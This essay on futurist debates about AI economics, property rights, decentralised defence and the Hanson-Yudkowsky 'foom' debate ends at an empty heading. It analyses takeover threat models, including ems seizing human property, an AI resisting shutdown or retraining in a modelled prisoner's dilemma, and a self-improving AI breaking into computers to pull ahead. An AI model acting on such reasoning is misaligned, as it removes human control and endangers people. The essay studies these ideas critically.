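The world economy now doubles roughly every fifteen years. Hanson expected an em economy to double every few weeks, and he used one month in his calculations, at which rate the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. His main reason was that factories could produce new workers as fast as they produce other equipment. He estimated that a modern machine shop takes one to three months to make machines equivalent to its own. He also noted that growth sped up enormously when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming. Another jump of similar size, he wrote, would give a doubling time of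 between a week and a month.

Very few people would need to become ems. Once engineers had scanned about 1,000 people who could compete for jobs, and had found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, Hanson expected nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of running an em. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans" (a clan is all the copies of one original person). Ems might work twelve hours of each day as they experienced it. Short-lived copies, which stopped or retired after finishing the day's task, would do most of the work. Ems would be poor only in that they had little to spare, since comfort in virtual reality is cheap and they would not suffer hunger or disease.

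A typical em would think roughly 1,000 times as fast as a human. The whole era might last a year or two, which typical ems would experience as one or two thousand years.

Humans could not earn wages. But they would start out owning everything the em economy grew from, so as a group they could live very comfortably on their investments. Their share of the world's wealth would fall, but the amount they owned would rise quickly. Hanson called it "a reasonable hope" that they would become the retirees of the new world. People today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on.

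The book is mainly a forecast. Hanson assumed that ems would be cheap, then used standard findings from economics and other fields to work out what would follow. He usually assumed competitive markets with little regulation, because these simple cases are easier to analyse. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, quotes Hanson's estimate that his analysis would be useful in at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions were right. Allowing for the chance that they were wrong, Hanson put the overall figure at 10 per cent or more.

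Hanson's explicit recommendations take up little of the book and are close to those he made in 1994. He wanted faster progress in modelling brain cells, more diversified investments, and institutions that ems and humans shared. He did not propose abolishing regulation to bring about the em world, but he thought that world did well by the utilitarian test of how many creatures have lives worth living. He asked readers to see it from its residents' point of view before rejecting it.

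Alexander rejected it because he feared that employers would adjust ems' minds until they could think of nothing but work, perhaps by controlling the parts of the brain that produce pleasure. If most ems refused, employers could copy the few who accepted. This weakens Hanson's appeal to the ems' own point of view, because if employers chose ems for being easily satisfied, their satisfaction is poor evidence that their lives are good.

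Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, thought the growth forecast was the book's craziest claim. In a review for Econlib, he wrote that zoning laws alone could prevent such growth, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. Hanson replied that earlier jumps in growth had also had to overcome obstacles. Caplan answered that an economy doubling every month would have to clear new obstacles faster and faster. If he was right, human investors would get rich more slowly than Hanson expected, but they would have more time to notice problems.

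### Law before values

In *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that law was more important than giving machines the right values, which was what most people who worried about AI wanted to do. He had just attended a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values.

Hanson asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for a place where they knew people, where their skills were worth something, where goods were cheap and where nobody would rob or kill them. They would hardly consult a survey of the inhabitants' moral opinions. Similarly, a country choosing immigrants should want capable people who obey the law. Hanson argued that as long as robots were not vastly more capable than humans, people should likewise want them to be productive and peaceful. People needn't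 care much what robots wanted if the robots got it through trade.

Later, when robots were far more capable, humans would be like people choosing a country to retire to. They would have no skills to sell, so they would need the robots to respect their property. Hanson thought the robots could keep doing so if they used the same law among themselves. A robot that helped rob humans would then weaken the rules that protected it from other robots.

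The argument holds only if there are many robots and none is strong enough to do without the law. An AI that overtook all the others would have no reason to fear them. Hanson expected the conditions to hold because he doubted that a single AI would suddenly pull ahead in this way.

Katja Grace, a researcher who also writes about AI risk, agreed with part of this. It makes little difference to her whether a stranger shares her tastes, since he will satisfy his own and not hers. But people who wanted to give an AI human values hoped it would want *them* to have what they wanted. She wrote that this would, in principle, be far better than trading with it.

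Grace still expected law to matter more in practice, because outsiders cannot check a powerful machine's values. Only its makers know what values they tried to give it, and everyone else would have to trust their honesty and skill. She compared AIs to companies. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but it is almost impossible to establish whether its decisions about breaks are the best ones by some agreed set of values. She thought, however, that if the first AI were so powerful that only its programmer had any say, its values would probably matter most.

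Her reply shows that the choice between law and values depends on how power is distributed. It also leaves both of them with the problem that laws can change. In Overcoming Bias' *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson proposed strict enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, so that older generations could pay younger ones to stay loyal to them. He hoped that such contracts would become so entrenched that later generations would be afraid to break them. A commenter replied that 100 trillion AIs might vote to remove oxygen from the atmosphere, because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They could supply oxygen to the people already alive for the rest of their lives and charge everybody born later. This would break no contract, and 10 billion humans would not have the votes to stop it.

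Hanson acknowledged that his approach might not work in every scenario, but he thought it easier and safer than trying to prove that no later generation of machines could acquire bad values. That comparison is fair if proof is the only alternative. People could also combine his approach with efforts to give machines good values, since a machine that cared somewhat about humans would have an extra reason to obey the law that protects them.

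### Small risks in a fast society

In the same review, Caplan asked how long the retirees would keep their property. Ems live through millennia in a single human year, so even a small risk in each em generation would soon add up. If each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, he calculated, the chance of a seizure within one human year would be around 40 per cent.

Such risks accumulate quickly. If the risk is 1 per cent per generation, humans have a 0.99 chance of surviving each one. Their chance of surviving 1,000 generations is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, which is about 0.00004, or 1 in 23,000.

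Hanson's own figures imply a smaller risk. Caplan's 40 per cent implies about 100 generations a year. If typical ems run 1,000 times as fast as humans and a generation takes about 25 years, as among humans, 40 generations pass in a human year, and Caplan's risk falls to about 18 per cent. Hanson also expected ems to stay competitive for perhaps a few centuries of experience before they retired. If a generation lasted 200 years, there would be five in a human year, and the risk would be about 2.5 per cent.

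The calculation also assumes that each generation's risk is independent of what earlier generations did, so that the hundredth is as likely to rob humans as the first. Suppose instead that em institutions have a 90 per cent chance of being sound, in which case no generation ever robs humans, and a 10 per cent chance of being weak, in which case each generation has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. The first generation's risk is again 1 per cent, but humans now have about a 90 per cent chance of never being robbed in all 1,000 generations. Each generation that passed without a robbery would be further evidence that the institutions were sound.

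The risk could also rise over time. The first ems would remember being human and might have human relatives, while later ones would know humans only as very slow people who owned a great deal. The precedent against taking humans' property might grow stronger with age, as Hanson hoped, but personal ties would probably weaken.

In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), Hanson replied to Caplan that "a reasonable hope" was quite different from telling people not to worry, and that he could say little about what would happen after the em era ended. Caplan answered that guarantees were irrelevant, because his argument implied that ems would probably wipe out humans about a year into the era. He asked Hanson to identify the flaw in that argument. Hanson's best available answer was that the risk might fall with each peaceful generation, but he would still have needed a reason to expect em institutions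 to be sound in the first place.

Caplan was not afraid of ems. He expected employers to copy only the most docile people, whose copies would be no serious threat. But docile ems would obey whoever controlled them, so their docility would protect the rest of humanity only if the ems' owners could not take everything for themselves.

### Futarchy and Hanson's politics

Hanson's trust in markets extends to government. In 2000 he proposed "futarchy", in which people would vote on goals and bet on how to achieve them. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. Traders would then bet on what that measure would be if a proposed law passed and what it would be if the law failed. They would get their money back on bets about the case that did not happen. If traders clearly expected welfare to be higher with the law, it would pass. The idea is that people who know something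 useful can profit by betting on it, which makes the prices more accurate.

Futarchy would keep elections and allow as much government as the traders thought useful. Its results could be only as good as the measure it used, because traders would have no reason to care about anything the measure left out. This problem is more serious in *The Age of Em*, where Hanson suggests that competitive em cities and clans might commit themselves to markets aimed at profit or long-term influence. Neither goal would include the welfare of humans who had nothing to offer.

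Hanson attributed others' fear of his future more to economics than to political loyalties. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he imagined a basically capitalist world in which religions, governments and criminals did not get too far out of control. He wrote that people who pictured that future would mostly fear for-profit firms and how they treated workers, so he was not surprised by the "deep terror" that many non-economists felt about competition.

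Hanson's proposals fit this description. He lists governments alongside criminals as things that might get out of hand. But he would accept a tax on uploads to compensate people who lost out, and he wanted courts strong enough to enforce contracts for a very long time. An anarcho-capitalist would reject the tax and have private firms run the courts.

### Property and contract rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar argument from law in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They propose that AIs that do not share human goals should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them. Barnett (2024) shared a draft of the paper online in August 2024, under the same title, and wrote that it matched many of his own views.

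Under present law an AI is its owner's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, so a capable AI has a reason to resist, and the company has a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma with invented payoffs. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000.

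A contract to keep the peace would be useless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 of them each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just require more bargains. That is true only if both sides are very patient. If each bargain is worth even 0.06 per cent less than the one before, the total never exceeds 5,000, however long they trade. A small chance that trade will end before the next bargain has the same effect, so the sort of risk Caplan described would also weaken the incentive to keep trading. Larger bargains would help.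 Salib and Goldstein also accept that if each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still the rational choice. Legal rights might then help by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

In *44*, a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked Salib why reputation would not be enough, since people mostly keep small promises without going to court. Salib answered that reputation works best in close communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly. He added that under present law a company could take any money its AI had earned. Hanson raised an early version of this concern in 1994, when he warned against treating uploads as property.

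The two proposals differ on what humans need to stay safe. Hanson's retirees have property but no useful work to offer. Salib and Goldstein think property alone would not protect people for long, because the AIs would have no reason to keep trading once they had bought the resources they wanted. They therefore hope that human labour will stay valuable through comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do them because the half hour is worth $500 to her. Similarly, an AI that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its computers, since people don't need chips to live. If it was short of energy, which people do need, it would do better to seize the supply and let them starve.

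This model treats all AIs as a single player, so it leaves out Hanson's reason for expecting ems to respect human property. His ems need property law to protect them from one another, and humans benefit from it too. Which account is more realistic depends on whether AIs would act together against humans. Neither helps against an AI so powerful that it could defeat humans while losing almost nothing and did not need to trade with them, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge.

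They would also deny AIs the right to improve themselves, to keep their affairs broadly private or to copy themselves without oversight, because an AI population that could copy itself freely might soon outnumber humanity many times over. Free copying makes Hanson's em economy grow, and restricting it was one of the policies he warned politicians against in 1994.

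## Decentralised defence and private order

Hanson's retirees would depend on courts to protect their property. The Extropians Max More and Tom W. Bell thought private firms could run both the courts and the police. Other decentralists started from the danger of new weapons. Eric Drexler, the programmer Mark Miller and later Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asked how a large number of independent defenders could prevent a catastrophe without putting anyone in charge of the world.

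### Order without a ruler

Max More took the idea of spontaneous order from the economist Friedrich Hayek. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) defines it as a pattern that develops without deliberate design. Markets form this way, as do crystals, whose atoms contain no plan of the whole. *The Politics of Transhumanism* quotes the Extropian principle as calling for "decentralized, voluntaristic social coordination processes".

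Bell applied the idea to law in "Privately Produced Law", a 1991 article for the seventh issue of *Extropy*, which also carried More's "Order Without Orderers". The previous issue had reviewed David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, the standard account of how such law might work. In Friedman's system, people pay competing firms for protection. If a customer of one firm accuses a customer of another of theft, the two firms can fight or take the case to a private judge. Fighting is expensive and drives customers away, so Friedman expected firms to agree on judges in advance.

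Bell also wanted somewhere to try this out. Bell and Taillandier describe his plan for Extropia, a settlement in international waters that would be "a society based on real consent" and not a state. It would later join a loose alliance of similar communities, with free trade and offshore banking. Expecting the Earth to remain "statist", More put his hopes in space. The Observer (1995) reported that Extropians in California were discussing a floating country made of old oil tankers, beyond the reach of tax authorities.

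Catastrophic risk was a small part of all this. Reboil's *Extropy* lists the contents of nearly all the magazine's 17 issues, and far more of the titles concern digital money, uploading and long life than disaster. Only one title is plainly about defence against new weapons, though titles are an imperfect guide, since an article on nanotechnology may well discuss its dangers. The economist Julian Simon contributed two articles, one against "scares about population and resources".

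The danger came up more often on the mailing list. In a 1996 argument about nanotechnology, Hanson mentioned private defence systems under privately produced law ("PPL"). In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that a free society with nanotechnology would be unstable, because any research lab could make either self-copying weapons or a computer far more intelligent than people. Such a society, he wrote, "would not last long enough for legal issues to become relevant". That September he said that if the nanotechnology company Zyvex succeeded, it should conquer the world at once, before anyone worse could. A list member replied that his greatest fear about the future was people who wanted to take over the world to protect themselves from "bad guys".

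Yudkowsky's remedy was alarming, but his objection to private law was sound. Friedman's firms keep the peace because they expect to keep doing business. A good reputation is useless to someone who releases a weapon that kills everybody, and no court would be left to order compensation. Moving to sea wouldn't help either if the weapon could cross water.

### Drexler's active shields

Drexler had taken this problem seriously from the start. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. A badly designed or hostile replicator might spread unchecked and consume the biosphere. He doubted that a ban would work, because compliance would be very hard to verify and anyone who broke the ban would take the lead.

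His answer was the "active shield", a network of small automated machines, spread through the environment, that would recognise and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells attack bacteria. Defenders would have time to plan a shield before the weapon existed, because engineers could design and simulate molecular machines years before they had the tools to build any. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann call this gap the "design-ahead" window in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*.

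Somebody would still have to build the shield first, and Drexler wanted the democracies to cooperate, reach the technology before anyone else, and hold their lead until defences were in place. He did not much trust governments, and warned that a state with machines for workers and soldiers would no longer need its people and could get rid of them. But he thought a lead held by open societies, which can argue about how to use it, was safer than an even race or a lead held by a dictatorship. His plan relies on governments, public research and something like a military alliance, all of which an anarcho-capitalist would object to.

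### Programs that buy and sell

Drexler sounded much more libertarian when he wrote about computers. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), he and Miller proposed "agoric open systems", from *agora*, Greek for marketplace. Computers were becoming too varied for any operating system to allocate their resources well by fixed rules, so Miller and Drexler suggested that programs buy what they needed from one another.

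In their sketch, every piece of memory and every slice of processor time has an owner, who charges rent. A program that uses them passes the cost on to the program or person it is working for, and may add a royalty for its author. Suppose a search program pays five units a minute to keep a large index in memory, which saves it eight units' worth of processor time. If other programs bid the rent up to ten, it saves money by deleting the index and computing its answers afresh. The price reflects the other programs' demand, so the search program can decide without information about who wants the memory or why. By the system's own measure, a program that earns more than it spends is adding value.

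Miller and Drexler expected small programs to form the equivalent of firms and follow orders within them rather than trade, because negotiating over tiny amounts would cost more than it saved. The result would be "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

They wanted "essentially pure markets" with a minimal legal framework, which is close to a minarchist's ideal society, but they explained why this ideal might suit software better than people. A computer system can expand its workforce by copying a program, and shrink it later, "without human anguish". More important for defence, it can make a rule impossible to break, whereas human law can only punish those who break it. Programs need no police if the system prevents them from reading or altering each other's memory, but people do need police because nothing in physics stops them from attacking their neighbours. This difference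 explains much of why the same man could want almost no government among programs and an alliance of democracies in the world. His active shields were meant to give physical matter some of the security that a well-designed computer already has.

### Nanarchy

The Extropians called a more radical proposal "nanarchy", a word they credited to Miller. It meant law enforced by tiny machines or robots without any human control. An issue of *Extropy* that More edited in the early 1990s made the case for it. The argument was that a civilisation with very advanced technology would expand fast, and rapid expansion is militarily unstable, since whoever gets briefly ahead may be tempted to attack and everyone else has reason to strike first. Many independent machines, answering to nobody and enforcing only a rule against aggression, could remove that temptation. The next issue printed a forum on the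 idea with Drexler, Hanson, the cryptographers Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, and Dinkelacker.

When the list argued about Yudkowsky's Sysop in 2001, Sandberg remarked that the article on nanarchy had already covered many of the same ideas. Both schemes are attractive because they offer a police force that nobody can bribe or capture. But the Sysop would decide for itself how to protect people, while nanarchy needs only machines that can apply one rule.

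Even one rule takes judgement to apply, though. A machine that forbids aggression has to decide whether a neighbour's experiment with a deadly virus is an attack, a risk or legitimate research, and with no human in control, its designers' mistakes would be permanent. Nanarchy may also be less decentralised than its supporters hoped. If no person or group could ever overrule the machines, everybody would live under the same law for good. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes a moral code that enforces itself everywhere, and nanarchy could easily become a singleton of this kind.

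### Goertzel after the AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel moved in the opposite direction from Yudkowsky. In 2015, four years after proposing the AI Nanny as a temporary guardian, he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* and argued that it exaggerated the dangers of AI. He wrote that Bostrom's arguments showed a catastrophe was possible, but that readers then discussed it as though Bostrom had shown it to be likely. He thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky pictured every advanced AI as a reward maximiser, and so mistook the problems of one design for problems with AI in general. He preferred to think of intelligence as open-ended, developing and changing its goals as it interacts with a changing world. He also objected to what he saw as elitism in both men, who seemed to him to favour leaving advanced AI to a small, select group, perhaps working in secret.

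In 2017 Goertzel helped found SingularityNET, an online market where AI programs from different developers can sell services to customers and to one another for a cryptocurrency. It closely resembles an agoric system. He hoped a general intelligence would emerge from many such programs and belong to no single company or government.

Goertzel's liking for decentralisation did not come from Extropian politics. In *The Extropian Creed*, an earlier essay, he recounted the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that future robots would regard humans as a failed experiment, and that some human cultures were worse failures than others. Goertzel wrote that, put that way, Extropianism began to look like "a dangerous and weird fringe philosophy". His liking for decentralisation is also partly consistent with his Nanny proposal, since he had wanted an open and international project to build it.

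If superintelligence is less dangerous than Bostrom believed, there is less need for Goertzel's Nanny to hold it back. But Goertzel also wanted the Nanny to stop small groups from causing mass destruction. An open market in AI services doesn't do that, and it might give such groups better tools.

### Watchers who watch one another

Miller returned to the problem in *Gaming the Future* (2022), written with Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler in 1986, and Allison Duettmann, who later ran it. The book warns of two traps. One is "small kills all", in which technology becomes so cheap that a handful of people can destroy civilisation. The other is a world government strong enough to prevent this, which would attract the people most eager to misuse it and would affect everyone if it failed.

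Foresight Institute's chapter on physical weapons, *Defend Against Physical Threats*, proposes "multipolar active shields". Sensors worldwide would collect encrypted data on how people used dangerous technologies, and machines would intervene when they detected an attack. No single body would run the system. Its parts would monitor one another, and if one attacked the public or another part, the rest would need enough combined force to stop it.

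Peterson and colleagues say this differs from ordinary surveillance because, under their preferred design, no human sees any information unless it meets criteria that everyone agreed on beforehand. They cite ThinThread, a programme at the US National Security Agency that kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause to unlock it. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a system that lacked those protections.

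The system would still require an enormous amount of surveillance. Few people have private reasons to handle uranium, so inspectors can look for it without intruding much on anyone's life. But a biological or nanotechnological weapon might come from a small laboratory with general-purpose equipment, and detecting it means monitoring activity at the molecular scale. Peterson and colleagues admit that readers "should be aghast" at this. Their proposal requires about as much monitoring as Bostrom's freedom tags, and they disagree with him mainly about who should control it. They even say that the finished system would have "an effective monopoly of force", a phrase political theorists normally use to define a state.

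Peterson and colleagues apply the same approach to AI. They argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence, far more capable than any individual, and that it serves people tolerably well because it has no single goal and mostly runs on voluntary exchange. In their view, if engineers could control the first superintelligent machine well enough to give it the right goal, they could instead release many such machines at once, with different owners and aims, to keep one another in check. Drexler had suggested in 1986 that AI systems could control other AI systems. To support people whose labour had lost its value, Peterson and colleagues would gradually give everyone tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space.

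Under the proposal, designers would not have to work out what humanity really wants, which Yudkowsky found extremely hard. But it still depends on machines obeying their various owners, and on whoever develops the technology first sharing it instead of using it.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin gave the position a new name, "d/acc", in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential development, the last an idea he shares with Bostrom. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others. Cleaner indoor air and ultraviolet lamps would slow any airborne disease, natural or engineered. Software with mathematical proofs of security would be harder to break into. He argued that such defences also protect freedom, because people who can defend themselves have less need of a powerful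 protector.

He has since accepted that AI may advance too quickly for defences to be ready in time. In *d/acc: One Year Later*, from January 2025, he favoured legal liability for harm done with AI, and described a stronger measure in case that was not enough. Makers of industrial-scale AI hardware would build in a chip that needed fresh approval every week from three international bodies. By withholding approval, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Each approval would cover every machine or none, so nobody could exempt particular machines. Although the "d" in "d/acc" stands partly for decentralisation, the plan would give three institutions a great deal of power. It resembles Hibbard's certificates for linked chips.

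In July 2025 Buterin criticised the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. He objected that the scenario gave the attacker powerful new technology but gave the defenders little of it. He argued that a world that could cure most illnesses within a few years could also filter its air and detect new viruses early. He still thought slower AI progress would be safer.

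### When one attack is enough

All these plans face an old military problem. The anarchist pamphlet *Transhumanism Implies Anarchism* (2017) describes it in terms Bostrom could accept: an attacker needs only one line of attack, while a defender has to cover them all. Central governments face the same problem, but they can hope to stop people from obtaining a weapon, whereas decentralists mostly have to make it ineffective once someone has it.

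In the 2001 argument over the Sysop, Robert Bradbury answered that people already live under constant attack from microbes, and that the immune system defeats most of them without anyone having to think about it. Atkins asked, fairly, how he was supposed to come up with an immune system against nanotechnology. The comparison is also weak because, although immune systems have protected the human species well enough, over the centuries plagues have killed a large share of the people who relied on them.

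An attacker may have to get through several defences. Suppose there are three, and each fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, only one attack in a million gets through all three, and a thousand attempts have about a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a disaster. But if all three defences run on the same insecure software, and one attack in a thousand exploits it, that chance rises to about 63 per cent.

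For this reason Peterson and colleagues treat secure computing as a precondition for everything else. They say programmers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. The operating-system core seL4 has a mathematical proof of its security and survived a determined trial attack, though the proof assumes the hardware behaves as specified. But companies have built trillions of dollars' worth of software on foundations that nobody can secure. Peterson and colleagues hope to replace it gradually, the way cities strengthen buildings against earthquakes when owners renovate them. They also expect that after a terrible breach, frightened organisations would spend even more on the methods that had just failed.

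Biology is harder to defend because nobody can redesign the human body to be safer. Clean air and early detection could greatly reduce the deaths from a pathogen that would otherwise kill billions, so they are worth having even if they only limit the damage. But if a single release of a weapon would kill everyone, limiting the damage would not be enough, and the decentralists would need their defences in place beforehand.

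The country that first learned to build a worldwide shield could also use the technology to attack, and its rivals would know it. Even if nobody wanted a war, each country would have reason to strike before the others did. Peterson and colleagues propose that every country deploy the shield at the same moment, from designs open to all, but they write of the pressure to strike first, "We see no simple answer to this challenge." Drexler's answer in 1986 was to make sure that the democracies developed the technology first.

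## Would one AI project pull ahead of the rest?

Drexler's plan for active shields relied on the democracies reaching the technology first and staying ahead until their defences were ready. Early AI thinkers disagreed about how large such a lead could get in AI, and this explains much of their disagreement about politics. Markets, regulation and treaties would have no time to take effect if one project outran everyone else within days, and the future would then depend on the goals of that project's machine. These institutions would have a chance to work if progress were slow and rivals shared in it.

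### Goertzel's dividing line

During the argument over regulation on the SL4 mailing list, Ben Goertzel wrote on 23 May 2003 that the key division was between people who expected a hard takeoff, in which a radical insight let one AI improve itself very fast, and people who expected AI to arrive gradually. He thought a gradual arrival would leave room for regulation and careful peer review, while much of the Singularity Institute's writing was more relevant to a hard takeoff. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring. Hibbard (2003) quoted him three days later in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*.

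Hibbard himself expected the transition to take years or decades because machines would need time to learn. He argued that a machine cannot reason well about horses until it has connected the word with how horses look, sound and smell. After that, it would need experience to acquire good judgement. People take decades to mature, and higher animals generally take longer than lower ones, so a superintelligent machine might need a great deal of experience. He also doubted that anyone could hide such a machine for long in a country with as many whistleblowers as the United States.

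The argument about maturing is weak, because a company can run many copies of a machine at once and combine what they learn. But Hibbard accepted Goertzel's division, and wrote that worrying about regulation was pointless if the change came before governments could react.

### Yudkowsky's case for a runaway AI

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one AI project would pull ahead of the rest. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden leap far beyond everything around it. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that some people should work on making it friendly. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless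 to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10. Yudkowsky went further in his own posts, calling a fast, local leap "likely".

Yudkowsky began with feedback, using bonds as an example. If a bond's owner spends the interest, the total received grows by the same amount every year, but if the owner uses it to buy more bonds, the total grows exponentially. He thought human progress had so far lacked the most important feedback of this kind. Evolution produced the human brain, and people used their brains to invent science, but they have not used science to redesign the brain. An AI that could improve its own program would have this feedback, because its research would make it a better researcher.

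Yudkowsky illustrated this with computer chips. Suppose that researchers who run as software need 18 months of their own time to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third takes 4.5, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. He used the example to argue that a trend which held while human brains did the research would be unlikely to continue once the researchers ran on the computers they were improving. He did not take the calculation literally, since physics sets limits and real progress is uneven.

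Hanson had objected in 1998 that each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had met no such obstacle on the way to human intelligence. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the later steps in human evolution did not take much longer than the earlier ones. This is some evidence about progress up to the human level, but little about progress beyond it. For that, Yudkowsky relied on the many visible flaws in human thinking, such as the time scientists spend clinging to bad ideas. Hanson replied that noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy does not mean you know how to build a car.

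Yudkowsky also expected the change to be abrupt. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 more and grows if it leads to 1.0006. Similarly, an AI might improve itself slowly for years and then cross a threshold, perhaps after renting far more computers or breaking into badly protected ones.

All the AIs might speed up together, so none of this shows that one would leave the others behind. Yudkowsky expected a single winner because he thought AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Two AIs might see the same apple, but each might store what it learned in a form the other could not read. He pointed out that programmers in 2008 did not buy ready-made knowledge to plug into a new AI. So an AI's improvements would mostly stay with it and help it make the next ones.

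### Hanson's case from history

Hanson preferred to start from economists' studies of growth, which researchers had tested on many past events. He counted only three times in the last few million years when growth sped up greatly and stayed faster, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Chimpanzees gained nothing from the first, but latecomers to farming and industry still did well. Hanson thought this was because people had got better at spreading innovations, and he expected the trend to continue. Three cases are very few, and he himself called them weak evidence.

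Hanson also looked for someone who had tried to do what Yudkowsky feared, and found Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse most of them had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have ever been so far ahead on such an important technology. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few great insights are not enough, because useful tools also depend on thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools only slightly improved the team's ability to invent, since the team still had ordinary human brains.

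By the end of 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson had traced much of their disagreement to how minds work. Yudkowsky thought intelligence came mostly from architecture, the basic design of a mind, which a few deep insights might transform. Hanson thought it came mostly from content, the knowledge and skills a mind accumulates. He calculated that twenty insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, would make it about a million times as effective, but he thought even that was nowhere near enough for a feeble machine to overtake the whole world. He compared minds to cities, arguing that New York works well because of countless details and that nobody worries that the inventor of a brilliant theory of cities will use it to take over the world.

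He based his policies on this forecast. He wanted developers to show, perhaps by buying insurance, that they could pay for any harm their AIs did, and he expected insurers to test the machines and slow development where necessary. Developers who feared that a competitor would win everything could swap shares or exchange information with it. These measures take time and need courts that the leading project cannot ignore.

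### Where each gave ground

Hanson came close to saying that his politics depended on his forecast. He had warned that people would see Yudkowsky's project as an act of war, but added that Yudkowsky should go ahead anyway if sure of his forecast. Hanson, a well-known sceptic of regulation, also thought governments would probably regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons if most AI researchers shared Yudkowsky's belief in foom.

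Hanson's own scenario also allowed for a sudden winner. If computers were already cheap when one group made the last breakthrough in brain emulation, that group could become enormously rich. It might then try to turn its wealth into an overwhelming military advantage, especially if it believed its rivals would do the same. He therefore asked people not to describe new technologies as wars, in case the description came true.

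In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky softened his claim about speed, saying that a foom lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week. Hanson commented that if people noticed the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Someone replied that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but not unheard of. Secrecy therefore matters as much as speed, which makes Hibbard's whistleblowers relevant again.

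When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky raised an argument by Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to their original debate, that a company whose emulations ran 10 per cent faster would soon control the whole market. Hanson objected that being slightly better at one thing is rarely a big advantage. Yudkowsky accepted that the company would not take over in practice, but only because real markets are inefficient. Hanson accepted that the whole world's growth might become very fast, and that a project was more likely to pull ahead if it moved faster relative to everyone else. He also agreed that somebody should be working on Yudkowsky's scenario. The audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it, with many more people undecided.

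### What a three-month lead is worth

A lead of a given length matters more when progress is faster. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one is three months ahead. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is about 1.09 times as capable as its rival, which users might hardly notice. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable. The advantage is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time.

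Fast growth does not guarantee a single winner, as Hanson's forecast shows. He expected an economy of emulations to double about once a month, but he expected innovations to leak to rivals. If rivals could copy every advance within a week, the leader would be only about 1.2 times as capable as they were. Even a leader 8 times as capable as each of its rivals might not defeat ten of them together. Yudkowsky doubted that capability adds up in this way, since four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human.

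Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about secrecy. Hanson wanted shared standards and leaks because they keep competitors close together. Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience that he would prefer more secrecy. He said it would help small groups stay ahead and made him feel slightly better about the outcome. He thought agreements to share technology might prevent anyone from dominating through nanotechnology, but he expected that in AI, even after years of honest sharing, one more discovery could give a participant the option of taking over the world.

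### How the forecasts look in 2026

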